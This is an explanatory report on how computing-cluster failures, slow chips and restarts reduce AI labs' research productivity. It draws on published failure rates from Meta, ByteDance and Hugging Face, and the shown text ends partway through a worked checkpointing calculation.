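# How the reliability of computing infrastructure affects research productivity in AI labs

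## How AI labs use computing clusters, and what reliability means for them

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop artificial intelligence, train and test their models on computing clusters. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one problem. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and at that size something is usually going wrong, such as a chip breaking, a program crashing or a machine running slower than the others. A cluster's reliability is how much researchers can count on it despite these problems. Research productivity is how much progress a lab makes relative to the resources it uses, such as researchers' time or computing. Reliability affects productivity because labs get most of their evidence about which ideas work from running programs on these clusters.

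### The machines and the queue for them

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of training, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A node is one server, which in many clusters holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and disks. Data moves faster within a node than between nodes. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built the small language model SmolLM3, reports these speeds for one cluster: 786 gigabytes per second between GPUs in the same node, 42 between nodes, and little more than 1 from the slowest shared file system.

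Researchers usually submit jobs to a scheduler rather than picking machines by hand. A job is a program together with a request for a number of accelerators, and the scheduler is software that queues jobs and starts each one when enough machines are free. At Meta in 2024, jobs ranged from a single GPU running for a couple of minutes to programs spanning thousands of hosts, the company's word for nodes. Research clusters run many small jobs beside a few very large ones, which take most of the capacity. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that on one cluster at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time.

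### One idea on its way through a lab

SmolLM3 is a convenient example because Hugging Face published the steps as well as the result. One idea behind the model was intra-document masking, which stops a model from relating a passage to unrelated documents in the same training sequence. The team hoped this would help the model handle long texts.

An idea like this starts with a small experiment. To test most choices about the model's design, the team trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 45 billion tokens (pieces of words), changing one thing at a time. Each test took about a day and a half on one node of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

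Researchers then evaluate the models. They track the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, but a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict. So the team also tested each model on sets of questions, using only 1,000 questions from most sets to get results faster, though with some noise.

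Changes that pass the small tests go into a larger one. For SmolLM3, this meant training the full 3-billion-parameter design on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text in the final run. Labs with much bigger models often test on a smaller one instead. Kimi K2's developers, for example, tried some of their ideas for the trillion-parameter model on one with 3 billion. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will almost certainly hurt a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test before it can be trusted. Masking and the other design changes for SmolLM3 passed, as each improved the results or left them about the same.

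The full training run started only after that. It used 384 H100s in 48 nodes for nearly a month to train on 11 trillion tokens, which took 276,480 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour). The more than 100 experiments, debugging and a restart took another 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the combined total.

Across a whole company, experiments take up a much larger share of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These estimates have wide error bars, and they cover more than Hugging Face's figures do, including synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Even so, a study of reliability that looks only at the famous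 month-long runs will probably miss most of the computing that researchers use. Denain and Wu add that experiments tend to keep their chips less busy than final runs do, because of waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging.

### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text. It needs further training to answer questions or fix software, and reinforcement learning now makes up a large part of that training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. The model receives a task, such as a bug to repair, and generates an attempt, which may involve many rounds of running code in a sandbox (an isolated environment). A program or a second model scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats. According to figures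 cited in the paper, generating attempts takes around 80% of the time for reasoning tasks and 50% for tasks that use tools.

Attempts in reinforcement learning vary widely in length. *Heddle* (2026), which presents a system for managing them, reports that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median. If training waits for every attempt to finish, most of the cluster sits idle while the last few finish. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), calls this long tail a persistent bottleneck, and now runs nearly all its reinforcement learning asynchronously. Training starts as soon as enough attempts are ready and interrupts the unfinished ones, which resume afterwards with the updated model. As a result, some attempts come at least partly from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

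Labs arrange the hardware for generation and training in different ways. DeepSeek has the same chips alternate between the two. Nvidia used separate machines for Nemotron 3 Super, an arrangement that *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes as simpler to deploy. This work can rival pretraining in scale. The lab Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks to generate over 100 million attempts, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

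A reinforcement-learning job has more places where a fault can start, because it depends on the chips that train the model, the chips that generate its attempts, the sandboxes, and the transfer of new parameters from one group of machines to the other. In the systems that Chen and colleagues examined, losing one critical process could force the whole task to restart, including attempts that were going well.

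### Why thousands of chips wait for one

Large pretraining runs are normally synchronous. In the simplest arrangement every accelerator holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. It computes a gradient, a list that gives for each parameter the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. The accelerators then average their gradients over the network, and every copy makes the same update. None of them can begin the next step without that average. Leaving aside any overlap between calculation and communication, the time for one step is

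*T*(step) = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ) + *T*(communication)

where *t*ᵢ is the time that accelerator *i* needs for its share. The slowest chip sets the pace because the formula takes a maximum and not a mean. Suppose 383 chips finish in one second and the last takes a second and a half. Every step then lasts at least a second and a half, and the cluster loses up to a third of its output to a single slow part.

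Hugging Face saw this happen in a stress test in which engineers added nodes one by one. Past 14 nodes, the rate at which the machines could combine their data fell from 350 to 100 gigabytes per second, when the engineers had expected more than 300. One GPU had overheated and lowered its clock speed. Meta calls slightly slow or faulty hosts "extremely damaging" for the same reason.

A chip that stops altogether is the extreme case. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that one stalled process idles every process that depends on it. Large clusters have such failures often, even if each chip is reliable. Epoch AI calculates in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that if a GPU fails once in 50,000 hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every half hour.

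A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run's state, keeps such a failure from wiping out weeks of work. It has to include the optimizer's data as well as the model. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, keeps running averages for every parameter, and a run that resumed without them would behave differently. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* describes a common arrangement, using the Adam optimizer, that stores 2 bytes for each parameter and another 12 for the optimizer's data. For the 123-billion-parameter model that the Shanghai lab trained, that comes to about 246 gigabytes for the model and nearly 1.5 terabytes for the optimizer. A checkpoint also needs anything else required to resume the run, such as its place in the training data.

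Hugging Face saved a checkpoint every two hours, so the team lost at most two hours of training to a crash, plus the time to restart. Each new checkpoint also triggered a round of evaluations, so checkpoints were useful for research as well as recovery. Checkpoints can be lost too. On the last day of an earlier project, StarCoder, a leftover command in a script deleted the entire checkpoint folder. The team still had a copy from the day before, so it lost a day.

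### Available, predictable, correct

Researchers need a cluster's machines to be available, run at a predictable speed, and produce correct results. A cluster can do well on one of these and badly on another. The SmolLM3 run had trouble with all three.

Availability was the easiest problem to deal with. The team kept a copy of its 24 terabytes of training data on every node, so loading the data onto a replacement for a failed node took an hour and a half. To avoid that delay, the engineers kept a spare node with the data already loaded and used it for evaluations and development jobs until they needed it as a replacement.

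The speed problems took longer to resolve. Within hours of the launch, throughput (the number of tokens processed per second) fell steeply. The shared file system had run short of space and was moving parts of the dataset to slower storage, so the team copied the data onto the nodes, but the drops continued. The engineers then reproduced them on any single node they tried, which ruled out a bad machine. The drops came from the program that feeds data to the GPUs, which built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. Nobody had noticed this in the short experiments because they were planned for too few steps.

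The third problem triggered no alarm. The relaunched run went smoothly for two days, with steady throughput and a falling loss. But at about 1 trillion tokens, evaluations showed the new model doing worse than the company's older and smaller SmolLM2 had done at the same point. The new model was too big for one GPU, so the software split it across two, but it gave both parts the same random seed, which correlated starting values that should have been independent. The team confirmed this by training a smaller model with and without the split, then restarted the run from the beginning. This was a software fault, but silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong numbers without raising an error, can be just as hard to detect.

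### Four routes from a fault to lost research

The most direct loss is machine time. A crash throws away the work since the last checkpoint, and the machines sit idle until the job restarts. SmolLM3's restart and the related debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the project's total.

Faults can also delay other jobs, because machines that are broken, held as spares or repeating lost work are not available to the next job in the queue. In the Shanghai clusters, which reserved most of their capacity for pretraining, small evaluation jobs queued longest. Researchers often need the results of an evaluation to decide which experiment to run next, so a lab can lose days of research even when its chips are in use.

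A third loss is researchers' time. At the Shanghai lab, developers took turns on call to restart interrupted runs by hand, sometimes at night. Some faults appear only at scale and take skilled people to find. While training Nemotron 3 Super on about 1,000 GPUs, Nvidia's engineers kept running into port conflicts, in which one program checks that a network address is free but another takes it a moment later. Accounts of GPU-hours don't include this labour, which is probably the hardest of the four losses to estimate from published sources.

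Finally, a fault can lead a lab to a false conclusion. The seeding error in SmolLM3 had been present in the earlier 3-billion-parameter tests, but nobody suspected it because the results had made sense. Those tests presumably all had the same flaw, so comparisons between them may still have held. A fault that affects only some experiments is worse, since it can make a good idea look bad. In reinforcement learning, the model can also learn from the error. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes attempts that received poor scores only because a sandbox crashed or a file system failed. Training on those scores would have taught the model to avoid sound behaviour. The developers now log why each unsuccessful attempt failed and leave out those that failed because of the infrastructure.

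## How often training clusters fail, and what fails

A synchronous job needs all of its nodes at once, so a fault in any one of them stops it. This makes the job's mean time to failure (MTTF), its running time divided by the number of failures in that time, fairly easy to estimate. If each node fails *r* times a day on average and the job runs on *N* nodes, the job meets *N* × *r* failures a day, and

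MTTF = 1 / (*N* × *r*)

with the answer in days. A node that fails once in 150 days is a dependable machine. A job on 150 such nodes fails about once a day, and a job on 3,000 of them fails every 72 minutes.

Probability theory gives the same result. If each node fails at a constant rate of *r* per day, its chance of running for *t* days without a failure is e^(−*rt*). If nodes also fail independently, the chance that all *N* of them run that long is e^(−*rt*) to the power *N*, or e^(−*Nrt*), and the average wait for the first failure is 1/(*Nr*). Neither assumption holds exactly, since a bad switch can take out many nodes together and new machines often fail more than those that have been running for a while.

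### Meta's two research clusters

Some of the most widely used failure rates come from Kokolis and colleagues at Meta (2024), who followed two research clusters for 11 months. RSC-1 had about 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs and RSC-2 had about 8,000, and together they ran some 4 million jobs. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days (a node-day is one node running for one day). RSC-2, which served mainly computer vision research, had 2.34.

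It is unclear why RSC-1 failed nearly three times as often as the other cluster. Meta's engineers also replaced its GPUs about three times as often, and suggested that its jobs may have worked them harder. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood calls this a bad explanation in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, his notes on the study, and asks whether RSC-1 was simply older.

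At RSC-1's rate, a job on 128 nodes has a 44% chance of getting through a day without a failure. The formula gives these mean times for jobs of different sizes, next to the study's own figures:

| GPUs | Nodes | Failures a day at RSC-1's rate | MTTF from the formula | MTTF in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.0065 | 154 days | 47.7 days, measured |
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.83 | 29 hours | 7.9 hours, measured |
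| 16,384 | 2,048 | 13.3 | 1.8 hours | 1.8 hours, projected |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 106.5 | 0.23 hours | 0.23 hours, projected |

The formula reproduces both projections and misses both measurements, by a factor of about three at 8 GPUs and nearly four at 1,024.

Other writers often repeat the 7.9-hour figure. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training*, a blog post by a cloud-computing company, lists it with the two projections as a single series, although the 7.9 hours was measured and the projections were calculated from a much lower failure rate. The series implies that a job with 16 times as many GPUs fails only 4.4 times as often, which makes large clusters look more reliable than they are.

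Using the wrong cluster's rate doesn't explain the mismatch, because with RSC-2's rate the formula gives 80 hours at 1,024 GPUs, which is even further off. Crash loops, in which a job fails, returns to the queue automatically and fails again, don't fully explain it either. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job that did this 35 times. A few jobs like that would lower the average for their size, but not for single-node jobs, where the gap is nearly as large.

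The two measurements agree. Lockwood calculated that one failure every 7.9 hours on 128 nodes implies one failure per node every 42.1 days, close to the 47.7 days measured on single nodes. So failures seem to grow roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, as the formula predicts, but the measured times imply 21 to 24 failures per 1,000 node-days, while the projections use 6.50. The published numbers don't show why, but the two sets of figures probably cover different events or different jobs. For example, the measured times may include crashes that the study's rate leaves out.

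The choice of failure rate makes a large difference for the largest jobs. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every half hour, and one on 131,072 every four minutes. By the time the study appeared, Meta had trained a model on 16,384 GPUs and published how often the job stopped, which allows a rough check of these projections.

### What stopped Llama 3

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that the job stopped 466 times over 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

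For a job of this size, the formula gives 1.8 hours at RSC-1's rate and 5.0 hours at RSC-2's. The Llama 3 result falls between the two, far longer than the half hour that the measured times on the older clusters would imply. The comparison can't explain the earlier mismatch, because the chips were different and the Llama 3 count includes software faults, but it suggests that the lower rates are a better guide to a large, closely watched run.

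Lockwood and the Data Center Dynamics article *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* both reproduce the counts of interruptions by cause from Meta's paper on the model. The last column below shows each count divided by 419.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share as printed | Share recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
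| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Memory inside the GPU chip (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| All other causes | 74 | – | 17.7% |

Five of the six printed shares match their counts. The 30.1% printed for faulty GPUs, the biggest cause, does not, and press accounts copied it. Tom's Hardware attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to GPU problems, a total that seems to include the 30.1%. Recomputing the share from its count raises that total to about 64%.

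At the same pace, the 148 interruptions for faulty GPUs would have reached about 1,000 in a year, or 6 for every 100 GPUs, which doesn't mean that the H100 is a fragile chip. Even that rate probably overstates how many chips broke, because one bad chip can interrupt a job more than once and because, as Tom's Hardware notes, the category includes failures of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

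The mix of causes was different on the research clusters. Kokolis and colleagues found that major sources of failure included network links, GPU memory, the PCIe connections that join a GPU to the rest of its server, and the file-system mounts through which a node reaches shared storage. Many of the network failures came from a few nodes during a short period in the summer of 2024. A lab running its most important job that summer would have seen a much less reliable cluster than the annual average suggests.

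Lockwood cites the mount failures as a reason not to use shared file systems for training. A mounted file system requires each node's operating system to keep a working connection to a remote service, so storage problems also disrupt the node. He recommends object storage, in which the program itself requests data over the network and can retry failed requests. That might well prevent some failures, but researchers' own programs would have to do more of the failure handling.

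### Kinds of fault

A table of causes groups faults by the part that failed, but anyone trying to keep a job running also needs to know how each fault behaves and how much of the cluster it affects.

A static fault, such as an unresponsive GPU or a dead cable, is present every time an engineer checks. A transient fault comes and goes, often with load or temperature. A link may work on an idle machine but drop data once the whole rack heats up, so a short test after the crash finds nothing wrong and the node goes back into service. Silent data corruption is even harder to detect because the job continues with wrong numbers, and there may be no interruption to count.

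A fault's reach depends on what the failed part serves. A memory error usually affects one GPU. A failed power supply can stop a node, a switch can cut off a group of nodes, and a shared file system can stop jobs all over the cluster. The simple formula works best for faults confined to one node. In the study of Meta's research clusters, 3% of hardware failures on RSC-1 and 5% on RSC-2 occurred together with another failure of similar priority. The rest may not have been independent, because faults can also cluster over days, as the network failures did.

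### Why causes are hard to assign

When a large job stops, the error message often describes a consequence of the fault rather than the fault itself. The most common example is a timeout from NCCL, Nvidia's software for communication between GPUs. NCCL raises the timeout if a collective operation, a calculation in which every process has to take part, such as averaging gradients, hasn't finished within several minutes.

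Suppose a bug deadlocks one process in a program running on 1,024 GPUs, so that it never joins the next averaging step. The other 1,023 processes wait for it and eventually report a timeout in the communication software. An engineer who opens the logs finds over a thousand messages about communication and perhaps nothing from the process that caused them. The engineer could easily blame the network, although it worked correctly. Kokolis and colleagues warn against this mistake, and Meta (2025) lists misattributed failures among the difficulties of running AI clusters.

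Meta assigned causes to failures on the research clusters by comparing the time of each failure with the results of automatic health checks. It blamed a fault for a failed job if a check had detected the fault in the job's last 10 minutes or within 5 minutes after it ended. This rule is sensible, but it can pick out a harmless warning that happens to fall inside the window, and it misses any fault that no check looks for. One event can also produce several errors. When a GPU loses its connection to the server, for example, the GPU's driver, the PCIe check and the server's management system may all report errors, and someone has to decide which one to treat as the cause.

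Even the definition of a hardware failure varies. Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to hardware such as memory, processing units and network switches, while Nebius cites 78% from Meta's paper on the model. Both figures may be right, depending on whether the total includes suspected hardware faults or emergency repairs. Differences of about ten points between labs therefore don't necessarily mean that their machines differ.

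### Why better checks raise the failure rate

Health checks also affect how many failures are recorded. On Meta's research clusters, the checks ran every five minutes. If a node failed a serious check, the scheduler removed it immediately and restarted its jobs elsewhere. After a less serious warning, the scheduler let the node's jobs finish before removing it.

Suppose a cluster has 100 job crashes a month, and engineers can trace 60 of them to hardware. They then add a check for a type of network error they couldn't detect before. The check explains 15 of the unexplained crashes, and it also removes 10 nodes whose jobs would have finished without trouble. The recorded number of hardware failures rises from 60 to 85, even though the machines' reliability hasn't changed.

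The 10 extra interruptions are real, because the check stopped those jobs. They may still be worth it if the alternative was a slow node or a wrong result. A rising failure rate can mean that the hardware is getting worse or that the operators are getting better at finding faults, and a lab that runs few checks can report a low rate. Rates from different clusters, or from different years of the same cluster, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checks were in use.

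### Early faults in a new cluster

Failure rates in a cluster's first months can be far higher than those above. Prometheus, Meta's supercluster in New Albany, Ohio, links hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing The Register's report on Meta's own account, says Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators. Meta cut this to about 11 over the following year. The count includes almost any fault that forces a job to stop and return to its last checkpoint, so most interruptions may not involve a broken chip.

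Taken literally, the first figure means a job on 8,000 accelerators would have stopped every 86 seconds. Restarting a job on Meta's older research clusters took 5 to 20 minutes, so a job that size could hardly have made progress. Meta may have recorded the interruptions on smaller jobs and scaled the number up. At the same rate, a job on 72 accelerators would stop every 2.7 hours, which is bad but workable for testing a new machine.

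*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta's own account, reports a mean of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the training of the Muse Wonder models. The mean rose to over 54,000 after later changes that included fixes to firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Since 8,000 GPUs use 192,000 GPU-hours in a day, a mean of 47,000 corresponds to about 4 interruptions a day rather than 11.

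ServerNews reports that Meta is aiming for two interruptions a day per 8,000 accelerators, and also for 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Two a day works out to 96,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, so these are evidently the same goal, and the daily figures are in the units they appear to be in. The daily figures of 11 and 4 must then describe different things. Perhaps the 11 covers all jobs on the cluster and the 4 only the Muse Wonder runs, or the two come from different months. Either way, 11 is the wrong number to quote for Meta's best recent training runs.

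Engineers expect some improvement with age. Lockwood mentions the Weibull distribution, a standard way to describe how failure rates change over time. In its usual form the rate at age *t* is

*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*λ*) × (*t*/*λ*)^(*k*−1)

where *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the direction. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the MTTF formula applies. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls with age, because weak parts fail early and leave sounder ones behind. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises as parts wear out.

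This weeding out can explain only part of the 99% fall on Prometheus. Meta also updated firmware, continuously monitored the links between chips, stress-tested equipment before using it and kept some accelerators in reserve. The published figures don't separate the effect of these measures from the effect of age, so another lab with the same hardware may not get the same improvement just by waiting a year.

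### Why a rack of 72 chips fails differently

One reason for the poor start was a new design. NVLink connected eight GPUs in Meta's H100 and H200 servers, but in the newer systems at Prometheus it connects 72, a group called an NVLink domain. The links within a domain are much faster than the ordinary network, so labs use them for the parts of training that exchange the most data.

The most important of these is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several GPUs. NVIDIA's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* describes a setup where one copy of the model, or one part of it, fills a whole domain. Every GPU in the domain then holds a piece of every layer, and no layer can be computed without all its pieces. If one GPU fails, the other 71 still work but sit idle until the software replaces the failed GPU or divides the work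 differently.

Scattered faults affect more of a cluster when its GPUs are in larger groups. Suppose that 0.1% of the GPUs are broken at a given moment, at random. With groups of 8, the chance that a group contains at least one broken GPU is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. With groups of 72, it is 1 − 0.999⁷², or 7%. The same number of broken GPUs affects almost nine times as much of the cluster, unless the lab can work around them. To limit the effect, Meta ran jobs on 64 GPUs in each group of 72 and kept the other 8 as hot spares.

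The bigger domain also has many more connections that can go wrong. *Meta Prometheus*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, reports 5,184 signal links in each domain, each carrying 200 gigabits per second. ServerNews reports over 600,000 links in total, which at that density would correspond to about 116 domains, or some 8,300 GPUs. With so many links, even a small loss of signal quality causes frequent recovery cycles, in which a link stops to re-establish its connection. These faults are often transient, which makes them hard to reproduce on a test bench.

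Meta built its first 72-GPU systems across two racks of 36 GPUs each, which required extra cabling between the racks. The next generation fits all 72 GPUs into one rack and needs fewer parts and cables. That should help reliability, but no separate failure rates are available for the two designs, and the second also benefited from a year of experience with the first.

### Power swings

Training can strain the electrical supply because thousands of chips do the same thing at the same time. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait, for instance at the end of a step or during a checkpoint. Their power draw changes even more when a job starts or stops. Tom's Hardware reported that these swings reached tens of megawatts during Llama 3's training.

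The newer racks make larger power swings possible. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta's single-rack design draws about 135 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the rack. If a job on 30,000 of these GPUs stopped suddenly, the load could fall by up to 56 megawatts, then return when the job restarted. ServerNews reports that tens of thousands of accelerators starting or stopping together on Prometheus could overload the equipment that supplies their power.

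An ordinary fault can therefore cause a power problem. When one GPU fails, the whole job stops, and the sudden change in load strains machines unrelated to the failure. How often this causes a second interruption is unknown. Neither Tom's Hardware nor ServerNews gives a count, and a node that shuts down because of unstable power may be recorded only as a node failure.

### The rates in one unit

The older nodes have eight GPUs each, so the number of failures per 1,000 node-days, the unit for the research clusters, equals the number of failures a day per 8,000 accelerators, the unit for Prometheus. The table converts the published rates to this unit and to accelerator-hours between events.

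| Cluster or run | Events included | Events a day per 8,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours between events |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1, rate behind the projections | Failures | 6.5 | 29,500 |
| RSC-2 | Failures | 2.3 | 82,100 |
| Research clusters, measured on 1,024-GPU jobs | Failures, perhaps defined more widely | 23.7 | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | Unexpected interruptions | 3.8 | 50,700 |
| Llama 3 | All interruptions | 4.2 | 45,600 |
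| Prometheus at first | Interruptions | about 1,000 | about 190 |
| Prometheus about a year later | Interruptions | about 11 | about 17,500 |
| Muse Wonder training | Interruptions | about 4.1 | about 47,000 |
| Prometheus after further fixes | Interruptions | under 3.6 | over 54,000 |

The numbers are less comparable than their common unit suggests. RSC-1 and RSC-2 are the safest to compare, because the same team applied the same definitions to both. The two Prometheus figures from ServerNews are also comparable if Meta counted interruptions the same way throughout the year. But the figures of 11 for Prometheus and 6.5 for RSC-1 don't show that Prometheus was less reliable, because the first includes almost anything that sent a job back to a checkpoint, while the second comes from failures on a cluster running smaller and more varied jobs.

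Comparing Llama 3 with Muse Wonder is fairer, since both figures describe interruptions while Meta was training a large model. But the Muse Wonder figure also covers reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues don't specify whether it includes planned stops. If it does, the rate per accelerator barely changed, from 4.2 interruptions a day to 4.1; otherwise, it got slightly worse. The newer accelerators do more arithmetic than an H100, though, so Meta probably still completed more training between interruptions.

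## How interruptions and slow machines become lost training time

A job that stops ten times a day and recovers in five minutes each time loses less training time than one that stops once and takes three hours to recover. To measure the training time lost to failures, a lab therefore needs to know how long each stop lasts as well as how often the job fails. It also needs to know how fast the job trains between stops, because slow parts can waste as much computing as broken ones.

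### What one interruption costs

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published some of the most detailed timings of training interruptions. Its paper *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the time lost to an interruption into three stages. Detection lasts from the fault until a person or program notices it. Localization is the search for the machine or code responsible. Failover returns the job to where it stopped, which involves finding replacement machines, setting up their software, loading the last checkpoint and repeating the steps completed since that checkpoint.

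The length of the early stages depends mostly on whether the fault produces a clear error message.

| Stage | Clear error message | Job hangs without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | about 1 minute | until a timeout, often 30 or 60 minutes |
| Localization | 2 to 15 minutes | over an hour and a half in one case |
| Failover | often over 10 minutes at 10,000 GPUs | the same |

Hangs made up about a tenth of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months. Faults that corrupt results can take even longer to trace, and in one case engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty GPUs. Another 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. Engineers don't have to detect or locate a fault in these cases, but the job still goes through failover, so even a cluster that never broke would lose some time.

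Suppose a job on 8,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and a GPU fails 18 minutes after the last one. Monitoring software detects the failure in 1 minute, finding the bad machine takes 5 minutes, and replacing it and restarting the job takes 10. The job then repeats 18 minutes of training. In total it loses 34 minutes, or about 4,500 GPU-hours, and more than half of that is repeated work. If the GPU had hung silently until a 30-minute timeout, the job would have lost 63 minutes, or 8,400 GPU-hours.

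Larger jobs stop more often and take longer to restart. In ByteDance's tests, stopping a job and putting it back in the queue took 7.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 12.8 minutes on 16,384.

### ETTR, goodput and MFU

The effective training time ratio (ETTR) is the share of a run's elapsed time in which training made new progress:

ETTR = *R* / *W*

where *R* is productive time and *W* is elapsed time. In their study of Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues count as elapsed all the time a run spent either running or waiting in the queue for machines. They exclude three things from productive time: repeating work after an interruption, restarting, and pausing to write checkpoints. An ETTR of 1 means that the run never waited or repeated anything.

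Goodput is the useful work that a cluster completes per unit of time. Dividing it by the most the cluster could complete in that time gives a share between 0 and 1. Kokolis and colleagues use ETTR for single runs and goodput for the whole cluster, but the terms aren't standard. Google Cloud's "runtime goodput", for example, is close to ETTR.

Large jobs reduce goodput disproportionately. Doubling the number of GPUs in a job doubles its failures, and each failure idles twice as many GPUs. The job therefore loses four times as many GPU-hours, even if each restart takes the same time.

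Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures how hard the chips work. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training.

MFU = (FLOPs per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOPs per second of one chip)

The numerator of MFU includes only the arithmetic that the model needs. Time spent moving data or waiting for another chip lowers MFU because the chips process fewer tokens per second.

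Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports effective training time above 90% and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) between 38% and 43%. This means the cluster was training almost all the time but used less than half of its arithmetic capacity. In the main configuration of 16,384 GPUs, each GPU performed about 400 trillion operations per second, against a peak of nearly 1,000 trillion.

Suppose another run's chips reach an MFU of 55% while they train, but failures hold its ETTR to 50%. If MFU excludes the stops, multiplying the two gives the share of peak arithmetic that went into new progress, about 28%. A run with an ETTR of 90% and an MFU of 41% reaches 37%, so it gets more done on the same hardware even though its MFU is lower.

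MFU tends to fall as a job grows. *MegaScale* (2024), which describes a ByteDance training system, reports a fall from 59.1% to 55.2% as engineers spread a 175-billion-parameter model over more GPUs, up to 12,288. They kept the amount of data per step constant, so each GPU had less to calculate between exchanges with the others. These figures are higher than Llama 3's, but MFU is relative to a chip's own peak, so a faster chip can have a lower MFU and still train more quickly.

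Improving one measure can also make the other worse. During two long runs at ByteDance, engineers repeatedly stopped the jobs to install faster code. One run trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and its MFU rose by a factor of 1.25. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its MFU rose by a factor of 1.58, but its ETTR was lower than the dense run's. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the extra optimizations and the restarts and code reversals that came with them. Such upgrades can still be worthwhile. If one raises MFU by 25% and reduces ETTR from 97% to 95%, the run completes 22% more training a day.

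### From failure rate to ETTR

We can estimate ETTR from a job's failure rate if we make a few assumptions. Let *F* be the job's failure rate, which is the number of nodes multiplied by the failure rate of each node. Let *u* be the time needed to restart, *t* the training time between checkpoints, and *w* the time training pauses to write each checkpoint.

In an elapsed time *W*, the job has *FW* failures. After each one, the job takes time *u* to restart and must repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average the job loses half an interval of work, *t*/2. Failures therefore take up *FW*(*u* + *t*/2) of the elapsed time.

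The job also pauses for *w* after every *t* of training. Making *R* of new progress, including the pauses, takes *R*(1 + *w*/*t*). These two amounts together make up the elapsed time:

*W* = *R*(1 + *w*/*t*) + *FW*(*u* + *t*/2)

Moving the failure term to the left and dividing gives

ETTR = *R*/*W* ≈ (1 − *F*(*u* + *t*/2)) / (1 + *w*/*t*)

Kokolis and colleagues reach the same formula for long, high-priority runs that spend little time in the queue. They also give a longer version that includes queueing.

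The only term that a lab can change at no cost is *t*. Frequent checkpoints mean less work to repeat but more pauses. For small losses, the part of the overhead that depends on the interval is roughly

*w*/*t* + *Ft*/2

This is smallest where its slope, −*w*/*t*² + *F*/2, equals zero, so the best interval is

*t* = √(2*w*/*F*)

This is the Young–Daly interval, named after J. W. Young and J. Daly, who published work on it in 1974 and 2006. At this interval, the two parts of the overhead are equal. Because of the square root, a job that fails four times as often should save twice as often.

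The interval between saves doesn't need to be exact, which helps because a lab rarely knows its failure rate precisely. Saving twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, increases this overhead by only a quarter.

### A job on 2,048 nodes

At RSC-1's rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, a job on 2,048 nodes (16,384 GPUs) fails once every 108 minutes. Suppose restarting takes 5 minutes.

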